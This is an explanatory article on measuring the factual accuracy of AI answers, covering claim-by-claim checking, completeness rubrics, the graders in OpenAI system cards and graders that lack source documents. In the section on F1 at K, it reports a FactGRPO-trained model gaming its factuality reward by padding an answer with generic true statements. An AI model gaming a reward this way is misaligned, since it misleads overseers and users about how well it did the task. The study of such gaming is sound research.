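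Some scoring rules treat an unsupported claim as a smaller fault than a contradicted one. Jung, Viana Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, compare AI answers with Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical studies. They multiply the share of claims that the review supports, $s$, by one minus the share that it contradicts, $c$:

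$$\text{precision} = s\,(1 - c)$$

If the review supports six of an answer's ten claims and doesn't address the other four, the answer scores 0.6. If the review contradicts two of those four, the score falls to 0.48. Unaddressed claims lower the score even if they are true.

JSFactCheckBench makes one exception, for claims that something hasn't happened. If an answer says that the Japan Meteorological Agency hasn't announced extreme heat for April, and none of the pages mentions such an announcement, the annotators mark the claim as supported. This is reasonable for public announcements, because they usually leave a record. But the verdict is weaker than one based on a page that addresses the claim, because the search may have missed the announcement.

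### What it took to label the claims

Niwa and colleagues drew their questions from a collection about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. For each question they generated two answers, using models picked at random from a pool of eleven. The pool included GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and most of its models were from 2023 and 2024. Because the 21% error rate was measured on older models and on questions that are easy to get wrong, we can infer little from it about how often a current model is wrong.

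A program searched the web for each claim and kept up to ten pages from an approved list of sources. The list includes:

- Japanese government, university, company and other organisational sites
- members of the national newspaper association
- companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange
- 322 sites that Japanese Wikipedia had cited at least twice in articles on subjects such as politics and disasters

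The list of approved sites leaves out blogs and two fact-checking sites, because a fact-checking article might reveal the verdict. A fixed list keeps annotators from relying on whatever page they find. But an approved site can still host a poor page, and a company's own site can serve as evidence about its products. The search also skipped PDFs, which take too long to read, so it would miss any official notice published only as a PDF.

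Three professional annotators independently labelled every claim. If only one found a page that settled a claim, that page determined the label. A majority vote decided between "supported" and "refuted". The work took 294 hours and cost about $7.50 per claim, or about $85 for an average answer of 11.3 claims.

Two other people then relabelled 50 of the claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. This suggests that the annotators read the evidence reliably, but it is a weaker test of whether they found the right evidence, because the two checkers received the passage that the annotators had used.

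### Why a claim needs a date

The passage that refutes the ambulance claim says that users "currently" pay nothing. If Japan introduced a charge, the claim would become true and the label, though correct when assigned, would become wrong. JSFactCheckBench therefore gives each label a reference time, the date as of which the claim is judged. Unless the claim specifies another time, this is the day the researchers collected the evidence, which was 15 February 2026 for the ambulance claim.

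Niwa and colleagues judged that the answers to 39 of the 85 questions, or 46%, could change over time, 21 of them within a year. For example, the answer to whether Apple's Vision Pro headset has a Formula 1 app depends on when someone asks, unlike the answer to whether baking soda cures cancer. Without a reference time, two graders who looked up the app a year apart could disagree and both be right.

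Some of the refuted claims may have been true when the models that wrote the answers were trained, because those models were older than the evidence. The claims would still mislead someone who read them in February 2026, but correcting them would require newer information rather than better reasoning.

A verifiable claim, then, is one that obtainable evidence could show to be true or false at a stated time.

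### How well models check the claims

Niwa and colleagues asked six models to label the 1,738 claims that the annotators had not marked as unevaluable. Four were small Japanese models that anyone can download, and the others were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. The table shows each model's macro F1 score when it was given the claims without the question or the rest of the answer.

| Evidence the model received | Four small models | GPT-5.1 | Sonnet 5 |
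|---|---|---|---|
| The passage the annotators had quoted | 0.69–0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| A longer extract from the same page | 0.57–0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Short extracts from up to ten pages | 0.46–0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The models scored between 0.44 and 0.60 from memory alone. Evidence clearly helps, but even the best models were well short of perfect when given the deciding passage. The larger models lost a few points when they had to find that passage in a longer extract, and almost nothing more when they had to choose among pages. Three of the small models lost much more in total. A real fact-checker would have a harder job, because the researchers made sure the extracts contained the quoted passage.

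Telling the models the reference time changed scores by at most 0.06 and sometimes lowered them. The effect was statistically significant for three of the small models and for neither of the large ones.

Showing the small models the question and the whole answer lowered their scores much more. One of them, LLM-jp-4, labelled 54% of claims as supported when it saw the deciding passage and the date. With the question and answer added, it labelled 93% as supported, and its score fell from 0.74 to 0.37. It seems to have treated the surrounding answer as evidence for the claim, despite instructions not to. The scores of GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 fell by at most 0.06.

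The annotators also marked whether each claim directly answered the question (a main claim, such as "calling an ambulance is free") or only added related information (a side claim, such as "the hospital may charge for treatment"). All six models were 4 to 12 percentage points less accurate on main claims than on side claims, and the gap was statistically significant for three. Sonnet 5 labelled 77.0% of side claims correctly but only 67.0% of main claims. Side claims outnumber main claims by about 2.5 to 1, so the overall average mostly reflects accuracy on side claims. Sonnet 5 ranked first on that average but fourth on main claims.

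Niwa and colleagues don't establish why this happens, but they rule out the possibility that the main claims had a different mix of labels. About 54% of both groups were supported, 15% refuted and 30% unsettled. One plausible cause is that the questions come from misleading posts, so the main claim is usually the disputed point, while side claims are often background that a page states outright.

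The rule about things that haven't happened may also contribute. A direct answer to a question about a rumour often denies that something happened, and the annotators marked such a denial as supported if no page mentioned the event. The models' instructions didn't include this rule, so a model that found no mention of the event and chose "not enough evidence" would have followed its instructions but been marked wrong. Comparing the models' accuracy on denials with their accuracy on other main claims would test this.

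### True answers that leave things out

"In Japan, dial 119 for an ambulance" is true, so it passes any check for false statements, even though it doesn't answer the question about cost. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) write in *DRBench Pro* that factuality checks "cannot penalize omitted knowledge". A grader can detect an omission only if it has a list of what the answer should contain.

In *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025) measure accuracy and completeness separately. Their method, DeCE, starts from a reference answer written by a legal expert, with the required information marked. To measure accuracy (precision), a model breaks the AI answer into separate points and counts how many the reference answer supports. To measure completeness (recall), the model turns the required information into criteria and counts how many the AI answer meets. Because these criteria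 contain the facts, checking an answer against them takes no legal knowledge.

In one example, the question concerns the expert statements that Minnesota requires in medical malpractice cases. The reference answer supports four of the AI answer's six points, for a precision of 0.67. The AI answer meets three of the four criteria, for a recall of 0.75. Yu and colleagues combine the two in a score that gives recall more weight:

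$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R} = \frac{5 \times 0.67 \times 0.75}{4 \times 0.67 + 0.75} \approx 0.73$$

Precision in DeCE measures agreement with the expert's reference answer, so a valid court case that the expert didn't list counts as unsupported. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had a median recall of about 1 but a median precision of about 0.42. Yu and colleagues conclude that larger models are more complete but sometimes inaccurate. The low precision could also come from correct points that the reference leaves out, since a fuller answer has more room for them. The paper acknowledges this weakness in the precision score, and it is one reason for giving recall more weight.

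The comparison with human experts also favours the recall half of DeCE. On 100 answers, DeCE's recall scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the experts' recall scores, against 0.56 for GPTScore, a more general way of grading with a model. On precision, both methods had a correlation of 0.69, so DeCE's advantage came from detecting omissions.

*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) introduces GAMUT, a benchmark designed to test factual completeness. Its 1,813 questions, such as what a dish is and how to cook it, are about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. A model drafted the rubrics from web research, and people revised them. The average rubric has about 15 checks.

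Completeness is hard to define when many different answers would be acceptable. If someone asks which dishes use an ingredient, requiring every dish is too strict, and requiring one particular dish is arbitrary. For a list of seven dishes, GAMUT has an essential check for naming any two and a less important check for each of the seven. An answer neither gains nor loses points for naming a dish that isn't on the list.

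GAMUT also distinguishes a missing fact from a wrong one. A check that the answer meets counts 1, a partly met check 0.5, a missing fact 0 and a contradiction −2. With $M$, $P$, $S$ and $C$ as the numbers of each, the score is

$$s = \frac{M + 0.5P - 2C}{M + P + S + 2C}$$

The benchmark calculates this separately for essential, valuable and background facts, then combines the results with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An answer that meets six of ten essential checks and omits the other four facts scores 0.6 on that category. Adding a seventh fact raises the score to 0.7 if the fact is correct but lowers it to 0.36 if it is wrong, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model has more than about a 70% chance of being right.

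The table gives the results for four of the 14 models tested.

| Model | GAMUT score | Met | Partly met | Missing | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 55.2% | 11.5% | 29.2% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1% | 45.3% | 13.5% | 38.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.2% | 29.7% | 12.6% | 54.3% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 5.1% | 14.2% | 9.2% | 68.3% | 8.3% |

Omissions far outnumber contradictions for every model. Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted the rubric less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro but scored lower because it left more out. A test that counted only contradictions would have ranked Claude higher.

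Some facts are missing because the model didn't recognise the object in the image. For example, a model that doesn't recognise the dish can't explain how to cook it. When the questions named the object, Gemini's score rose to 73.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had also drafted the questions and rubrics and served as the main grader. Using Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader produced the same ranking of all 14 models, which is good evidence that Gemini didn't favour its own answers when grading. Both graders used the same rubrics, so the comparison can't show whether the rubrics favoured facts that Gemini tends to mention.

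A completeness score also depends on how much the rubric includes. In DRBench Pro, the best research agent, Claude Opus 5, scored 57.04% on a measure that combines breadth and depth of coverage. But the benchmark has 44,102 criteria for 144 questions, about 306 per question, which a model generated from links between Wikipedia articles. Few readers would want a report that covered all of those, so a score of 57% doesn't mean the report left out nearly half of what they needed.

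A completeness rubric cannot replace a check for false statements, because GAMUT penalises a contradiction only if it concerns a fact in the rubric.

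## How is a long answer fact-checked claim by claim?

A long answer is rarely all true or all false, so a single verdict isn't very useful. The usual solution is to break the answer into atomic claims, each asserting one thing, then check them separately and count how many are correct.

The method goes back to FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 to check biographies written by language models. Two other teams extended it in 2024: Wei and colleagues with SAFE, and Song and colleagues with VeriScore. Most later systems follow roughly the same steps:

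1. A model splits the answer into atomic claims.
2. It restores missing context, for example by replacing "she" with a name.
3. It drops anything that evidence couldn't settle, such as an opinion.
4. A program searches for evidence on each remaining claim, either on the web or in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia.
5. A model reads the evidence and gives a verdict.
6. A formula turns the verdicts into a score.

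*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) explains that the three original systems differ mainly in how they prepare the claims. FActScore splits answers into claims in a way that suits biographies and not much else. SAFE handles other subjects, clarifies vague references and removes claims that are irrelevant to the question. Song and colleagues objected that this relevance check also removed many checkable claims, so VeriScore leaves it out. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, and because it reads the neighbouring sentences while extracting them, it doesn't need a separate step to clarify references.

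### A sentence that splits badly

Suppose an answer about Marie Curie contains this sentence: "She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband and Henri Becquerel, and eight years later she became the first person to win a second, an astonishing achievement." All the checkable parts are true, but splitting the sentence carelessly could produce these claims.

| Extracted claim (invented) | Problem |
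|---|---|
| She became the first person to win a second | It's unclear who "she" is, and a second what |
| Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize eight years later | The starting date is missing |
| Marie Curie was the first person to win the Nobel Prize in Physics | This is false (Wilhelm Röntgen was), and the answer never claimed it |
| Marie Curie's achievement was astonishing | This is an opinion |

A careful split would drop the opinion and produce four claims that make sense on their own:

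- Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie.
- Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Henri Becquerel.
- Marie Curie won a second Nobel Prize in 1911.
- Marie Curie was the first person to win two Nobel Prizes.

Even careful splits of the same answer can lead to very different scores. Suppose the answer had one wrong digit and gave the year of the first prize as 1905. The wrong year would make the first two claims false, and also the third, since "eight years later" would now mean 1913. Only one claim in four (25%) would be true. Another splitter might put the year in a claim of its own ("Marie Curie received the physics prize in 1905") and write the third claim as "Marie Curie won a second Nobel Prize eight years after her first". Then four claims in five (80%) would be true.

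Splitting is also unstable. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. It also extracted things that weren't claims. From a biography of the singer Mindy Smith, it took song titles such as "One Moment More" and marked them as supported. From another biography, it extracted two versions of the claim that the subject was a community leader, which differed only by a typo, and counted both.

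### Finding evidence and reaching a verdict

A search can go wrong even when the claim is clear. A search to check that Marie Curie was the first person to win two Nobel Prizes will probably return pages about Linus Pauling, the only person to win two without sharing either, and a hasty grader might think one of them refutes the claim. If the search finds nothing useful, VeriScore labels a true claim "unsupported", the same label it gives a false one.

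Scores depend heavily on where the checker searches for evidence. Amatya and colleagues applied five published methods of training models to be more factual to the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They checked each resulting biography twice, first against web search results and then against the subject's Wikipedia article. For the untrained model, switching to Wikipedia lowered the average number of supported claims per biography from 12.0 to 5.5, and the average share from 35% to 14%. Two of the trained models scored slightly below the untrained one when checked against web search results, but above it when checked against Wikipedia. Changing the evidence affected the scores more than any of the training methods did.

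Graders can also reach different verdicts from the same evidence. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, collected 11,943 claims by Gemini 2.5 Pro, each citing a YouTube video. Three models judged whether the transcript and other text from the video supported the claim. Depending on the judge, 3.7% to 18.7% of the claims were unsupported. GPT-5.2 was the strictest, because it more often decided that a claim overstated its source. In a sample of 102 claims, it rejected 12 that a human annotator had accepted. The annotator wasn't necessarily right about all 12, since people can reasonably disagree about when a summary becomes an exaggeration.

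A claim usually counts as supported if at least one passage clearly supports it, even if others contradict it. Some later systems changed this rule. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) uses a checker called FactReasoner, which weighs all the passages together. Each claim starts with a probability of 0.5, while a reliable source might start at 0.99. A model estimates how strongly each passage supports or contradicts each claim, and how far the passages agree with one another. The system combines these estimates with the starting probabilities to calculate a final probability for each claim. It labels the claim true above 0.5, false below 0.5, and "unverified" at exactly 0.5. Two equally reliable pages that disagree with equal strength would cancel out, but such an exact balance must be rare, so "unverified" probably applies mostly to claims that no passage addresses.

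Research agents, which cite their sources, need a further distinction. If the cited page doesn't support a claim, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, check the claim against every page the agent retrieved. If another page supports it, the agent has only cited the wrong source, and if none does, they call the claim a fabrication. They tested six agents on 100 tasks chosen to provoke errors. About 32% of the claims by Salesforce's agent failed the first check, compared with 22% for OpenAI's. But two thirds of the Salesforce failures were wrong citations, and OpenAI's agent had the higher rate of fabrication, 14.6% against 10.6%. (A "fabricated" claim in this sense can still be true, if the model remembered it from training.)

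### Precision, recall and F1 at K

Let $T$ be the number of claims extracted from an answer and $S$ the number that the evidence supports. Factual precision is the share of supported claims:

$$P = \frac{S}{T}$$

Precision alone favours short answers, because a model that makes a single supported claim scores 100%. In experiments by Amatya and colleagues, a model trained with a method called FAITH answered requests for a biography with about three words. On average, its answers had a precision of 37%, the highest of the six models, but contained only 0.4 supported claims.

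A measure of recall has to reward detail. Ideally it would compare the answer with a list of everything worth mentioning, as the completeness rubrics in the previous section do. SAFE replaces the list with a number, $K$, which is how many supported claims a sufficiently detailed answer should contain:

$$R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right)$$

F1 at K combines the two, and is 0 if no claim is supported:

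$$F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K}$$

Suppose an answer makes 15 claims, the evidence supports 12 of them, and $K$ is 20. Precision is 12/15, or 0.80. Recall is 12/20, or 0.60. F1 at K is therefore

$$\frac{2 \times 0.80 \times 0.60}{0.80 + 0.60} \approx 0.69$$

F1 at K scores are comparable only if they use the same $K$, which the researcher has to choose. A common choice is the median number of claims in the answers under test, so adding a model that makes many claims can lower every other model's score. The answer in the example would score 0.89 with a $K$ of 10 and 0.44 with a $K$ of 40. For the untrained Llama model's biographies, Amatya and colleagues found that F1 at K fell from 0.44 to 0.33 as $K$ rose from 5 to 29. Once irrelevant claims had been removed, one training method, FactGRPO, had a small but statistically significant advantage on biographies with a $K$ of 20, which was no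 longer significant with a $K$ of 23.

The score also doesn't depend on which facts an answer contains. If the answer in the example added five true statements about something else, it would have 17 supported claims out of 20, and its score would rise from 0.69 to 0.85. Models can learn to exploit this. A model trained with FactGRPO was asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. It replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. It received a factuality reward of 0.93, calculated as the number of supported claims divided by one more than the total number of claims.

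When Amatya and colleagues used a model to filter out irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on more general questions, excluding FAITH's very short answers. They also checked some of the filter's decisions by hand and found that it makes mistakes too.

### What people found when they relabelled 300 claims

In this October 2026 audit, two members of the team independently labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. VeriScore had accepted about half of the claims and rejected the rest. The annotators had to judge each claim using only the question, the sentence the claim came from and up to ten search results. They agreed that 24 of the 300 weren't claims at all.

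On the 203 claims where the two annotators gave the same verdict, VeriScore matched it 84% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65. Most of its mistakes were rejections of claims that the annotators judged to be supported. The annotators confirmed 97% of its "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. These percentages imply that VeriScore wrongly accepted about 4 claims and wrongly rejected about 28.

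Wrong rejections can inflate published error rates, because these are often the share of claims that the grader found no support for. The untrained model's biographies contained 27.6 claims on average, and VeriScore rejected 15.6 of them, an error rate of 57%. If 35% of those rejections were wrong, about 5.5 of the rejected claims had support. After also correcting for the few claims that VeriScore wrongly accepted, the error rate drops to about 38%.

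The distortion could be proportionally much larger for a more accurate model. By the same arithmetic, VeriScore rejected about 19% of the claims that both annotators considered supported. If it did that to an answer with no errors at all, it would report an error rate of 19%. An improvement from 4% to 2% would be hard to see behind so many false alarms. (This is a rough figure, since it comes from a small sample that the researchers had balanced by verdict.)

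Even the corrected rate of 38% combines false claims with claims that the annotators couldn't settle from the evidence. JSFactCheckBench would label the unsettled claims separately.

The audit's two annotators agreed on only 78% of claims, with a kappa of 0.50, and the 97% and 65% figures cover only those claims, which were easier to judge. This is why VeriScore could agree with their shared verdicts more often than they agreed with each other, and it doesn't mean that VeriScore is a better judge than a person. All the claims came from versions of one small model, and another grader might make different mistakes. The gap between the two figures is still plausible, because accepting a claim requires only one good passage, whereas rejecting it correctly requires a search that would have found such a passage if it existed.

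The relevance filter was similarly uneven. The annotators confirmed 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. The drops in precision after filtering are therefore too large, and Song and colleagues had some reason to distrust relevance checks.

### How OpenAI checked GPT-5

AI developers use the same method to test their own models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, a report on the model's testing released with it in August 2025, describes two graders and prints the full instructions for one of them.

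That grader was o3, an earlier OpenAI model. It checked answers to questions from two public collections, LongFact and FActScore. First, o3 listed the factual claims in an answer, writing each as a self-contained sentence and leaving out repetitions, fiction and anything irrelevant to the question. It then received the claims in batches of ten, with the question and the whole answer, and checked them with a browser. It could run at most three searches per claim, and had to mark each claim as true, false or unsure and give its evidence.

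The instructions address one of the problems in the Curie example by warning o3 that the first step may have extracted a claim incorrectly. They tell it to count an error only if the evidence also contradicts the original answer, so the false claim that Curie won the first physics prize would not count against the answer. The grader must see the whole answer to do this. In the tests by Niwa and colleagues, showing the whole answer badly misled the small models but had little effect on the large ones.

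The relevance rule is looser. A claim is relevant if its subject appears in the question or is related to something that does. If the question asks for a biography of Diego Suarez, garden designer, general remarks about garden designers would probably count as relevant because the question mentions the profession.

By this method, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, with or without web access. The grader was also o3, so the result could depend on which errors o3 fails to detect, a problem discussed in a later section.

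### The 75% agreement and the disputed claims

OpenAI's other grader also had web access. It looked for major and minor factual errors in answers to prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations. According to this grader, the share of claims with errors was 65% lower for the reasoning version of GPT-5 than for o3, and 26% lower for the faster version than for GPT-4o.

To validate the grader, people independently judged claims it had extracted and agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader "tends to correctly identify more factual errors than humans", which gave OpenAI confidence in the results.

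The raw agreement of 75% is hard to interpret without knowing how many claims each side accepted. Kappa would be 0.02 if both accepted 85% of them, and 0.48 if both accepted 60%. Still, 75% isn't obviously a bad result for this kind of work, since the two annotators in the October 2026 audit agreed only 78% of the time.

The argument for trusting the grader therefore depends on the inspection. The grader may well have been better than the human checkers, because checking dozens of claims is tedious, and a person who is tired or in a hurry will accept a plausible error. But a grader could find more real errors than people do without being right more often. Suppose there were 250 disputed claims, divided like this.

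| Verdicts on the claim (invented) | Claims | Real errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| Grader marks an error, person accepts | 200 | 110 |
| Person marks an error, grader accepts | 50 | 40 |

In this example, the grader found 110 real errors that the people missed, and the people found 40 that the grader missed. But the grader also raised 90 false alarms, while the people raised 10. The grader was therefore right about 120 of the disputed claims (110 + 10), and the people were right about 130 (90 + 40). OpenAI's finding would still be true, even though the people were slightly more accurate. The system card doesn't give the numbers needed to rule this out.

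It also doesn't report who settled the disputes or whether they knew which verdicts were the grader's. A grader that searches the web can supply links and a fluent explanation, while a human label may be only the word "correct". Someone settling a dispute who sees both is likely to find the grader more persuasive, whether or not it is right. A stronger test would give the disputed claims to outside experts and hide where each verdict came from.

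Inspecting only the disagreements would also miss any false claim that both the grader and the people accepted, because it would be among the 75% on which they agreed. The people judged only claims that the grader had extracted, so the test couldn't reveal errors in sentences that the grader had skipped.

These gaps cast more doubt on the absolute error rates than on the comparison between models. If the grader raises equally many false alarms for two models, the relative difference between them is larger than it appears. For example, if false alarms added five points to true error rates of 10% and 5%, the measured rates would be 15% and 10%, and a reduction of one half would look like one third. The comparison would be misleading if false alarms or missed errors were more common for one model than for the other.

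### What OpenAI does now

OpenAI's more recent tests use ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors, with identifying details removed. The new model answers the same prompts, and OpenAI reports how often it makes any factual error and how often it repeats the one the user flagged. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) both use this method, and an update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026), lists the same test.

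Checking for a flagged error is easier than checking a whole answer, because the grader has a specific statement to look for. The method depends on the user being right about the error, and the two system cards don't mention whether anyone verified the flags. The grader still has to check the rest of the answer to find any other errors.

GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, and repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol by both measures. The drop in repeated errors may overstate the progress, because the test uses conversations in which earlier models failed. A new model that was no more accurate overall, but made different mistakes, would also repeat fewer of the flagged errors. The count of all errors is less affected by this, though it too covers only questions that were hard for earlier models. OpenAI warns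 that the absolute error rates are much higher than in normal use.

Both cards include less about how the grading works than the GPT-5 card did. Their sections on hallucinations don't describe the grader or report how often it agrees with people.

In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI acknowledges a weakness in another grader, which looks for several kinds of misbehaviour in simulated ChatGPT conversations. To explain why some predicted increases aren't especially risky, OpenAI writes that fabricated facts are very rare and that the judge for them "is known to have lower precision", meaning that a larger share of its flags are false. In 2025, OpenAI took a different grader's extra flags as a sign that it was catching errors people missed. Both judgments may be right because the two graders do different jobs, but outsiders can't check either without a sample of the disputed claims.

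## What does a grader miss when it has no sources?

Unlike the fact-checkers in the previous section, many graders can't look anything up. They receive the question, the answer and perhaps a rubric, and must judge the facts from those. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a study of how to detect made-up answers, includes the instructions for such a grader. The grader must use only its own knowledge and reasoning, and look for warning signs such as suspiciously specific details, false confidence and contradictions within the answer.

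Those signs will catch clumsy inventions, but true answers can also be specific and confident, and false ones can be modest. RAGTruth, a collection of AI answers in which people have marked the errors, includes a modest answer that is false. A user asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The AI system found three passages and replied that they weren't enough to work out the cost, but the first passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, and possibly as much as $500.

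In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) showed this answer to a grader three times without the passages, and each time it found nothing wrong. The answer looked fine because a careful system should say it can't answer when its passages don't help. When the same grader also saw the passages, it caught the mistake and cited the prices.

If the three passages had contained no prices, the same answer would have been correct. A grader that sees only the answer has the same input in both cases, so it has no basis for giving different verdicts, however intelligent it is.

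Without sources, a grader can only fill in missing information from memory. That works for some claims, since its memory may well include the fact that ambulances in Japan are free. But it can't include the contents of three passages the grader has never seen. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) warns that a grader without outside evidence may also mark down a valid approach just because it is unfamiliar.

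### The same grader with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues used seven public datasets, including news summaries, translations and arithmetic problems. In the main comparisons, they kept the grader, its instructions and the scoring the same, and only added or removed the source text.

In the LLM-AggreFact dataset, people have labelled whether a document supports each claim. Three graders judged 1,100 of these claims with and without the document. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.775 and 0.795 with the document, but only between 0.565 and 0.587 without it, not far above the 0.5 that guessing would give.

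The most capable of the three, Claude Opus 4.8, costs 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash. On RAGTruth, where the graders had to quote the faulty text, Opus had an F1 score of 0.217 without the source, while Gemini scored 0.336 with it. The extra money did buy something once the source was available, because Opus then scored 0.476. (Stronger models have come out since, and they probably remember more. They still can't know what an unseen passage contains.)

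Withholding the source mainly caused more false alarms. Without the source, the three graders flagged 73% to 80% of the text in RAGTruth answers that had no errors, compared with 25% to 57% when they had it. On news summaries from a dataset called FRANK, Gemini without the article flagged 93% of the faulty sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 31% of the correct sentences, though it also found slightly fewer of the errors.

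The test design made false alarms more likely. The grader's instructions listed kinds of error to look for, and on these datasets Kumar and colleagues ran the grader three times and counted a complaint if it appeared in any run. A more lenient set-up might have missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms.

The source may also help a grader find more errors, but that is less certain. On a larger RAGTruth sample with 562 marked errors, Gemini found 366 without the source and 514 with it. A small model produced these counts by deciding whether each complaint identified the error. Under a stricter rule based on matching quotations, Gemini found 95% of the errors without the source and 92% with it. A grader that quotes most of an answer will quote the errors too, so the stricter rule overstates how many errors Gemini found without the source. But no person checked the small model's decisions,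 so the increase from 366 to 514 may also be partly an artefact.

Giving graders the source didn't always help. On summaries of long documents, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. On translations from English into German and Russian, graders with the source found 7 to 11 percentage points fewer errors. Many translation errors, such as bad grammar, are visible in the translation itself, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that the source text distracted the graders from them.

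Kumar and colleagues wrote down predictions with numerical targets before most of the experiments. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met their targets and 50 went in the expected direction. The failures were mostly attempts to derive exact quantities from a theory of control systems, while the basic predictions about graders with and without sources generally held. Publishing so many failures is reassuring, but all three authors work for the same company, Hosho, and they kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm when they wrote them. The result needs an independent replication.

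### How much of the source does a grader need?

A grader can do well with a small part of the source if that part is relevant to the claims being checked. On 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text. It found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the whole source. False alarms rose a little, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. When the researchers removed those sentences and kept the rest of the source, false alarms nearly tripled.

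Giving a grader the wrong document is worse than giving it none if false alarms matter. When the grader received a document that belonged to a different question, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. It also caught more of the real errors by chance, because it flagged more of the text. Mixing the right document with ten irrelevant ones did much less harm, lowering recall by 5 percentage points.

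Numbering the source sentences and requiring the grader to cite one for each complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer and lowered recall by only half a percentage point. But asking the grader to restate the source before judging lowered balanced accuracy on long summaries from 0.700 to 0.665.

### When a correct reference answer makes things worse

Many developers already have a reference answer for each test question and may want to give the grader that instead of the source. Kumar and colleagues tried this with Gemini on FRANK's news summaries and on short factual questions from another dataset, HaluEval. The table shows balanced accuracy.

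| What the grader saw besides the answer | News summaries | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | about 0.90 |

(For the factual questions, the grader saw the question in every condition.)

On the news summaries, giving the grader a correct reference summary along with the article removed most of the article's benefit. The grader wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences when it had only the article, and 70% when it had both texts. Suppose an article reports that a factory fire injured two workers and that an electrical fault caused it, but the reference mentions only the injuries. A new summary that mentions the fault is also correct, but a grader that compares it with the reference will find no support for that sentence.

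This explains why the reference is a poor substitute for the article, but not why the grader relied on the reference when it had both. Kumar and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that comparing two short summaries is easier than finding the relevant passage in an article.

A factual question with one right answer doesn't have this problem, because an answer that differs from the reference in substance is wrong. But the 0.919 exaggerates the advantage, because the correct answers under review repeated the reference, which made them very easy to accept. The gap was smaller on the false answers, where the grader caught 88% with the reference and 85% with the source.

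A grader may not follow a reference answer even when it has one. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that when researchers swapped a question's reference answer for a different one, graders tended to go by their own knowledge if it conflicted with the new reference. When the new reference matched a grader's existing belief, its accuracy was almost the same as with the original. The errors evidently came from the conflict, not from an inability to compare an answer with a reference. If a rubric states a newly lowered maximum dose, a grader trained on the old one could therefore still give the wrong verdict.

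### A small model that only compares texts

An entailment model takes two pieces of text and estimates whether the second follows from the first. It is much smaller than a chatbot and doesn't write anything. Kumar and colleagues used one called DeBERTa to compare the claims in an answer with sentences from the source. They arranged the results in a graph that links claims to the source sentences that support or conflict with them, and a program searched it for patterns that indicate an error.

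On 390 RAGTruth answers, this small system found 92.7% of the errors, while Gemini, given the same source, found 91.5%. The small system also raised fewer false alarms, 5.6 per error-free answer compared with 7.5 for Gemini. Without the graph, the same entailment model found only 64% of the errors using simple pairwise comparisons.

The system did badly when answers paraphrased their source. On 200 pairs of summaries from HaluEval, it flagged 96% of the false summaries and 92% of the correct ones, which makes it almost useless for this task. On LLM-AggreFact, its balanced accuracy was 0.621, lower than that of all three language models when they had the document. A developer might reasonably use such a system to check answers that closely follow their sources' wording, but most long-form answers paraphrase their sources.

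### Revising an answer on a grader's advice

Some systems send the grader's criticisms back to the model that wrote the answer and have it revise, so a wrong verdict can make a good answer worse. Kumar and colleagues measured this with IFEval, a set of prompts with constraints, such as length and format, that a program can check. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, wrote 1,080 responses and revised them once. The experiment also included factual questions and arithmetic problems, which only Llama answered. Gemini 2.5 Flash provided the advice for the revisions.

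| Condition | Constraints met | Factual answers correct | Arithmetic answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Advice from a grader without the source | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
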